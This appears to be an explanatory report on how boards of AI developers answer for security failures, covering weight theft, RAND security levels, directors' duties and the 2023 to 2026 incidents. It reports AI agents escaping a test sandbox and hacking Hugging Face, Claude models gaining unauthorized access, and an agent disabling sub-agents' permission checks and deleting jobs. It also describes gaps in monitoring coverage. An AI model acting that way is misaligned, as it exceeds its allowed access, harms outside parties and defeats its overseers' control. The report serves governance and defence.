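# How boards of AI developers are held accountable for security failures such as the theft of model weights

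## What a board must protect and to whom it answers

When an AI developer has a serious failure in protecting its models, research secrets or computer systems, courts, regulators and investors look to its board of directors, which has final authority over management. The rules come mostly from company and securities law and are much older than AI. Shareholders and regulators have already used them after thefts of customer data at other kinds of company. As of December 2026, no known court ruling holds an AI developer's directors personally liable for a security failure.

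### Model weights and why their theft is different

A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares this to renting a car without being able to examine the engine. Some developers publish weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Google with Gemma, so anyone can download and modify these "open-weight" models.

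Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of nearly everything the developer spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, to run the model. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The training figures are now dated, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

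A company that loses customer data can reduce the harm afterwards by warning the people affected, resetting passwords, replacing payment cards and paying for credit monitoring, and some of the stolen data goes out of date. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no comparable remedy, because it cannot alter, disable or retrieve the stolen copy. It may not even know that a copy exists, since the theft leaves its own file in place, and RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

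The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and the power to close an account are part of the service around the model, so they do not come with the stolen file. Developers train other safeguards into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. Whoever holds the weights can remove those too, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

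Who gets hurt matters most for accountability. Shareholders lose if a rival gets for free what their company paid for, but the company keeps its own copy and can still sell access to it. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon developed with a stolen model would mostly be people who own no shares and never dealt with the company. An ordinary data breach, by contrast, injures customers, whom the company has a commercial reason to keep. A theft of weights could therefore do great harm to the public and only modest harm to the company, and a lawsuit over the company's own losses would not cover the harm to the public.

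How much danger a theft adds depends on the model. RAND excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, and guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. A theft also adds less danger if open-weight models can already do the dangerous task. Thiergart replied that a rival who has caught up has more reason to sabotage the leader's models, so security still matters when there is little left to steal.

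### Four kinds of security failure

Weight theft gets the most attention, but a board may have to answer for other things as well. Security failures at AI developers fall into four kinds:

- Theft or leak of weights or research secrets. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online.
- Intrusion into a developer's systems. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, as *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' defenses, recounts.
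- Misuse of stolen access, in which the intruder uses a model without ever touching its weights. In April 2026 contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, the key opened Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, which was reachable for about two weeks.
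- A developer's own model breaking into outside systems. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Research secrets are harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied secrets they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a few stolen ideas can replace a great deal of hardware. A large weight file can sit on a few guarded servers, but ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and they can leave the building in a conversation. The experts consulted for the study rated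 human routes of this sort as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

When a developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems, the victim is another party and the developer has no outside criminal to blame. This has happened at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

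### How secure developers are

Directors can judge whether their company's weights are safe only by considering who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 study gave the industry a common way to do this by defining five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Its researchers interviewed some 30 experts and identified 38 ways to get at weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

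| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that resist copying, a program against insider threats |
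| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND wrote that level 5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also stressed that the benchmarks were not a compliance regime, so a developer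 does not break the law merely by being at level 2.

Since then, outside estimates have put the leading developers somewhere around level 3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching level 5, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4 and some much further behind. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading developers as broadly equivalent to level 3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and the coverage offers no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. These estimates agree fairly closely, but none rests on a published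 audit.

The firmest evidence is Anthropic's own admission. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its main security standard, ASL-3, aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard does not cover states with novel methods of attack or "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a director who hears "we meet ASL-3" should not assume that the company meets RAND's level 3. By August 2026 Anthropic was saying that neither it nor any other frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) could stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

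The meaning of "insider" has already caused one public dispute. Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an executive at one of those companies could order a team to copy the weights from its own machines. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think this worth the risk within a year. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that its protections extend to every cloud environment. Another member of staff said the threat was out of scope because people with authorized access at a cloud company count as insiders. Habryka thought almost no ordinary reader would understand the word that way, and he seems to have a point, since it is still unclear whose employees the February 2026 definition covers. This matters to a board because copies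 of the company's most valuable asset sit on other companies' premises, under promises whose limits even a careful reader can misunderstand.

Developers are still some way from the higher levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that on the current path they will not reach level 5 before AI automates AI research. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a target of July 1, 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's safety framework (a developer's published policy on severe risks) include RAND's level 4. But Anthropic states in the same policy that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It seems hard to fault directors for lacking a defense that nobody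 has yet built. It is fairer to ask whether they knew about the gap and what they spent on closing it.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. The directors, acting together as a board, appoint the chief executive, approve strategy and major spending, set the top executives' pay and supervise their work. The chief executive and the other officers run the company from day to day. One of them, often called the chief information security officer, is in charge of protecting its systems.

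Boards meet only a few times a year, so they pass detailed work to committees of a few directors each. The audit committee oversees financial reporting and controls and, at many companies, cybersecurity. A compensation committee handles executive pay, and another committee usually nominates new directors. A board may also create a committee for safety or security. All directors remain responsible for the tasks they hand to a committee.

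Directors are not expected to handle technical security work, but some security decisions reach them because they affect the whole business. RAND's level 4 calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises, vetting of investors, and a policy of putting leak prevention ahead of other company goals. A security chief cannot grant any of these alone. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of the Financial Times story, an Anthropic spokesperson recently said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Because developers are racing to release models, a delay of that length is as much a business decision as a technical one.

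Officers' accountability to directors, and directors' accountability to shareholders, is weaker at some AI developers than in the textbook model. One founder or a foundation may hold enough power to choose the board, and a privately held company has no public shareholders to object.

### Care and loyalty

Many large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law imposes two main duties on their directors and officers.

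The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and give a decision proper attention, but not to be right. Suppose a board listens to its security chief, studies the options, and chooses the cheaper plan, and thieves later steal the model weights. Delaware judges would ask whether the directors were grossly negligent in how they reached the decision, but would be reluctant to second-guess the decision itself. Most large companies' charters also contain an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

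The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director breaches it by steering a security contract to a firm he secretly owns. Directors also breach it if they know that the company is breaking a security law and deliberately let it continue, even if they gain nothing. Exculpation does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so whether anyone pays damages often depends on whether the board was disloyal or only careless. The duty of loyalty includes the oversight duty, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up and monitor a reporting system for central legal risks.

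Directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. As *Closing the AI Security Gap* observes, this requirement legally protects a board that spends on security for the public's benefit. But under the Delaware statute only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

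### Who can impose consequences

Courts can order directors and officers to pay damages, and they can order a company to compensate people it has injured or to change its conduct, but only when someone with the right to sue does so. When the company is harmed, the plaintiff is normally either the company, whose board decides whether to sue, or a shareholder who brings a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company. A person hurt by a stolen model could try to sue the developer for negligence but could not sue its directors for breaching duties they owe to the company.

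Depending on the law, regulators can investigate a company, fine it and demand changes in how it works. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, polices what companies tell investors, and it can ask a court to bar a person from serving as a director or officer of a listed company. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, though they have to prove much more than regulators do.

Investors can act without having to prove that the board did anything wrong. They can vote against a director, back a rival candidate or sell their shares. At a private company, they can decline to put in more money or use whatever rights their contracts give them. How much pressure this puts on a board depends on how many votes the dissatisfied investors hold.

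The board can act fastest. It can dismiss the chief executive or the security chief, withhold bonuses, and recover pay already awarded where the contract or company policy allows. Directors can also decline to renominate a colleague or press them to resign, but under Delaware law only a shareholder vote or, in rare cases, a court order can remove a director.

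## Security failures at AI developers and what their boards knew

At least ten security failures at AI developers became public from 2023 to 2026. Public accounts usually show what outsiders or employees obtained and when the public found out, but seldom when the directors did. The best-documented exception is a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, where press reports describe what executives and an employee told board members.

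### Weights that leaked

Two leaks of model weights are publicly known, and in both cases the files seem to have come from people the developer had trusted with them.

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a link to the model files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but said it would keep sharing the models with approved researchers. That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and the chair of its board, so at least one director had the complaint in writing. Nobody at Meta appears to have lost a job or any pay over the leak. In July 2023 the company released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download.

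The other leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar and surprisingly good model to Hugging Face. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was Mistral's. He wrote on X that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mensch did not demand its removal and suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader credit Mistral.

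Both companies could react calmly because each was already giving weights away or was about to. Their reactions are a poor guide to how the board of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would respond to a theft.

As of December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Intruders misused Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but they never had a copy of the model.

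This silence is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A spy agency that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, unlike whoever leaked LLaMA, who wanted everyone to have it. The developer might not notice the copying, or might notice and not disclose it. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year.

The lack of public reports is evidence against some kinds of theft. A criminal who published or openly sold a leading model would probably expose the theft, as the quick identification of Mistral's model suggests. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that no stolen copy of a leading closed model is circulating openly. Public evidence cannot settle whether a government secretly holds one.

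### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the warnings to its board

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when The New York Times reported that executives had told staff about it at a meeting in April 2023 and had also informed the board. The executives had not told the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

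Accounts of what the hacker got still differ. Reuters reported, in an investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, that the hacker stole details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. These accounts may be largely compatible, because according to Reuters, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub.

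In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about his fear that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the intrusion. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he and the company disagree about why. OpenAI told the Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

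That reply means that OpenAI's directors heard about the intrusion from management, and that some of them later heard from an employee who thought the company's defenses were inadequate. Their response, if any, to either message is not public. Most of the mid-2023 board left that November during the fight over the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it is unclear whether their successors saw the memo.

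Aschenbrenner was not the only one to complain. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Their complaints were quite specific:

- Most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work.
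- According to three of Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, including the "sandboxes", the closed-off environments in which researchers test new models.

The second complaint looks well founded in hindsight, since OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026. But Reuters did not report which directors heard which warning, or when, so it is unclear whether the board knew about this weakness.

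OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that its main repository contains no model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said it invests heavily in security. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

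Another set of warnings seems to have stopped below the board. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the July 2026 incident. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and the employees say that no extra security followed. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Times's reporters saw the messages, which makes this evidence firmer than recollections from unnamed sources, but it does not show that any outside director saw the emails.

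### Employees accused of taking secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying company files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to the indictment as reported in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. The files described the data center systems on which Google trains and runs its AI models. Ding was secretly working for one Chinese company at the time and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were at work.

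Google noticed when Ding, while in China, moved another batch of files to a personal account. He resigned on December 26, 2023. Three days later Google officials learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. The public found out in March 2024, when federal agents arrested him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

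Google said it had strict safeguards, quickly referred the case to law enforcement, and considered the theft an isolated incident. Its safeguards nevertheless missed about a year of copying. Directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, could reasonably have asked why, but there is no public account of when they heard about Ding or what they asked.

In a similar case, xAI says a former employee, Xuechen Li, admitted to taking its entire source code. It sued him and asked a court to stop him from working at OpenAI. In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to bring secrets with them. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. Briegleb's *No plausible claim* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in early 2026 but gave xAI until March 17 to amend it. The judge thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but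 saw no plausible claim that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets.

In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was accused of eavesdropping. On September 30 OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe someone put it there about two days earlier. On October 5 security staff found a similar device in a bag belonging to Alfozan, who had worked at the company since July 2025, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Agents arrested him on October 9, and the Justice Department announced the charge on October 13.

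According to a court filing described by Reuters, Alfozan had also searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. The charge remains unproven, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities have not established that the Saudi government took part or that any recording reached a foreign state. When Reuters asked OpenAI about older complaints from its staff, the company answered that its recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". This incident supports that claim, since OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days.

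In all three cases, prosecutors or the company pursued the person accused of taking the secrets. There is no sign that anyone responsible for guarding the secrets faced consequences.

### Weaknesses that journalists and researchers found

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. They included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and details of an unreleased model, which Anthropic's drafts described as its most capable yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, explains that the company's website management system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic then closed public access to the files. It blamed human error and said that the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems,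 customer data or security architecture. The harm was probably small, but Anthropic, which has promised to keep much more valuable files secret, learned of the exposure from a reporter.

On July 25, four days after OpenAI admitted that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into the company's internal code. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and they used an AI model made by Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, Hacktron said it stopped once it had proof and did not study or download the source code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. Hacktron made the breach public on September 18.

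OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but its first reaction was ungracious. For their Times investigation, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw a message in which Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to show the company's weaknesses. He later apologized, and OpenAI thanked the researchers. Directors have some reason to care about tone, because outsiders who expect a hostile reception may stop reporting what they find.

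Researchers at Cathedral Systems, a security startup founded by former US government staff, spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then used AI agents to attack the ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents got in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the data they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of which were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

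Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the press covered them later that month. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code, model weights or customer conversations. Anthropic's own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's story, Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Anthropic also said Cathedral broke the company's bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed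 its software suppliers better.

In September an Anthropic developer resigned publicly, complaining that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging tools such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. Cathedral read Slack messages at Anthropic soon afterwards. It is not publicly known whether the complaint reached Anthropic's directors, or when they learned about Cathedral.

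### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has the fullest public timeline of these incidents. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

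- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet from an environment meant to block it. An internal team noticed at about this time, as Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported.
- **June 27:** A security alert flagged related activity. The staff who responded decided that the test need not stop, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).
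- **July 5:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and later resumed testing. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen in May.
- **July 11 to 13:** The agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and limited private data.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it.
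- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** A security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI admitted this publicly.
- **July 24:** OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, was overseeing a review.
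- **August 26:** OpenAI published its technical report.
- **September 25:** OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of other organizations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the contact to July 17, which does not quite fit an earlier Reuters account. In that account, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and other sources say the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. They may mean the first conversation in which OpenAI admitted its part. Reuters also reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were.

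Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public admission, and Hugging Face, the victim, had to announce the hack before OpenAI realized that it was the cause. OpenAI accepts much of the blame, writing that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed, and that some of these warnings should have led it to act sooner. It already used a system for monitoring models' written reasoning on many training runs, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's main problem seems to have been that it failed to apply a safeguard it already had and to pass on what some of its staff had seen.

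OpenAI did not say in its summary when directors first heard of these events. The statement of July 24, given to Fortune (2026), shows that the committee was involved within three days of the public admission, but not whether it knew about the sightings in May and June. Outside reviewers have not established this either. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, published an independent report on the models' behavior, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, a period that began after the early warnings and ended before OpenAI discovered its role. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its internal investigation.

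The incident cost OpenAI money and delayed its work. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. The White House was monitoring the matter by July 23 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and state investigations followed. Senator Hawley, who had written to Zuckerberg about LLaMA, opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers involved in the investigation, for disputed reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). There is no public report of a director or senior executive losing a post or pay because of the intrusion.

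Other developers have had incidents similar to the three at Anthropic. Google's Gemini got into three outside systems, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), and the Times reports that Meta has disclosed an escape and attack. OpenAI's models have had the most known troubling incidents, about a dozen. That may be partly because OpenAI has looked harder for them, since MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* describes a broad review of its models' past activity on the internet. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that OpenAI had very bad security, though he added that its competitors were not much better.

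### The cases side by side

In the table, "not public" means there is no known public account of when directors learned of the incident. They may have learned of it promptly.

| Case | What got out or what happened | When directors learned | When authorities or the public learned | Who bore a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | By June 2023, when senators wrote to the chair | Public within about a week of release | Nobody known |
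| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal discussions of its technology | 2023, from executives and later from Aschenbrenner | Public in July 2024; OpenAI did not tell the FBI | Nobody known for the intrusion itself |
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI data centers | Not public | Google told law enforcement; public in March 2024 | Ding, convicted in January 2026 |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Not public | Public at once, confirmed within days | Nobody known |
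| xAI, 2025 | Source code, according to xAI | Not public | Through xAI's lawsuit | Li, as defendant |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Not public | Fortune told the company and published the same day | Nobody known |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | By July 24, when a committee was overseeing the review | Hugging Face told the FBI and the public by July 16 to 20; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | OpenAI, through delayed training; no director or senior executive known |
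| OpenAI and Hacktron, July 2026 | Access to employee accounts and internal code | Not public | Public on September 18 | Nobody known |
| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Alleged attempt to record executive meetings | Not public | Arrest on October 9; public on October 13 | Alfozan, charged but not convicted |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026 | Slack messages, transcripts, personnel and sales data | Not public | Public in late October | Nobody known |

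## How security information reaches directors

Directors rarely discover a security problem themselves. An engineer or an automated monitor detects it, and the report passes through the security team, the security chief, senior management and a board committee before it reaches the full board. Someone at each stage decides how much to pass on. Most of this filtering is sensible, because a large developer gets far more alerts than any board could read, but a serious warning can be lost at any stage.

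### From an alert to the boardroom

A monitor can raise an alert only about activity it covers. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, gives Anthropic's figures for two automated monitors that review how staff and internal programs use Claude models. One of them checks 25% of the higher-impact actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses software tools. The blogger adds that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all fell in the 0.2% group. If the sampling is random and an incident leaves ten separate records in that group, there is about a 2% chance that any of them is checked.

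Monitoring did not cover some activity. An Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of servers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

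Security staff review each alert, discard false alarms and pass on what looks serious. At Anthropic, an automated filter reduces the flagged activity to about 50 agent sessions a week, which researchers then read. The danger is that staff judge each alert separately, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion. If staff wrote down why they closed each alert, the next person could compare that reason with later alerts.

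The security chief turns the remaining alerts into trends, a few notable incidents and requests for money, leaving out technical detail and often near misses. The chief is also reporting on their own department, usually to an executive whose launch a bad report could delay. It therefore makes sense for a board committee to meet the security chief regularly without the chief executive present.

Senior management then weighs the warning against other business and gives the board a risk rating or a recommendation. By April 2025, OpenAI had a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, for part of this work. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had consolidated safety governance under the group. Such a committee can combine warnings from different teams, but if directors get only its conclusion, they may never learn that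 some members disagreed. Warnings can also reach executives but not the board, as apparently happened with the two OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring.

A board committee might spend an hour on security, and its chair might then summarize the discussion for the full board in a few minutes. The timing of these reports matters at least as much as their length. OpenAI took eight weeks to go from first sighting to public admission, a period that could have fallen between two quarterly board meetings.

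Giunta and Suvanto's *Board Oversight of AI* advises boards to ensure they get prompt briefings on significant AI incidents, the company's response and the effects. It also repeats an old rule for directors, "noses in, fingers out", meaning that they should ask questions but let managers run the company. Prompt briefing works only if the board has defined "significant" beforehand, because otherwise the managers responsible for a failure decide whether it is serious enough to report. For model weights, a sensible definition would include any unauthorized access to the servers that hold them, whether or not anyone copied a file.

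### The audit committee and the alternatives

US law and stock exchange rules require nearly every listed company to have an audit committee whose members are independent of management. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it must have the power and money to hire its own advisers. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require at least three members, all able to read financial statements.

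None of these rules assigns cybersecurity to the audit committee. The closest is the New York Stock Exchange's requirement that audit committees discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed on Nasdaq, which has no equivalent rule.

The audit committee often oversees security, for practical reasons. It already checks whether the company's controls work, and it regularly meets auditors who test computer systems. Its members are independent, and no other standing committee is an obvious choice. However, boards choose these directors mainly for their knowledge of accounting, and financial reporting already takes up much of their time.

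All three companies followed this pattern in the charters and annual filings they published up to 2025:

| Company | Committee that oversees cybersecurity | Where related subjects go |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Audit and Compliance Committee, which also reviews data privacy, legal and reputational risks | In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate risk and compliance committee, to settle a shareholder suit about antitrust |
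| Microsoft | Audit Committee, which reviews the security program with management | A committee on environmental, social and public policy matters follows responsible AI |
| Meta | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | A separate committee handles privacy and product compliance, a result of Meta's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission |

The committees have different names, but each company gave security to directors who also supervise the accounts, and none had a board committee for security alone. The charters use general terms such as "cybersecurity" or "data security", so whether directors hear about model weights in particular depends on what managers bring up and what the committee's chair asks for.

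A separate board committee could have members who understand computer security and have enough time to question the people doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Board Readiness for Oversight of Cybersecurity and AI Risks*, Touhill, Kenyon and Sanna (2025) write that a technology or product committee can help companies that develop AI. They recommend an independent technical adviser and say the full board should also consider making AI an agenda item. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices across the company.

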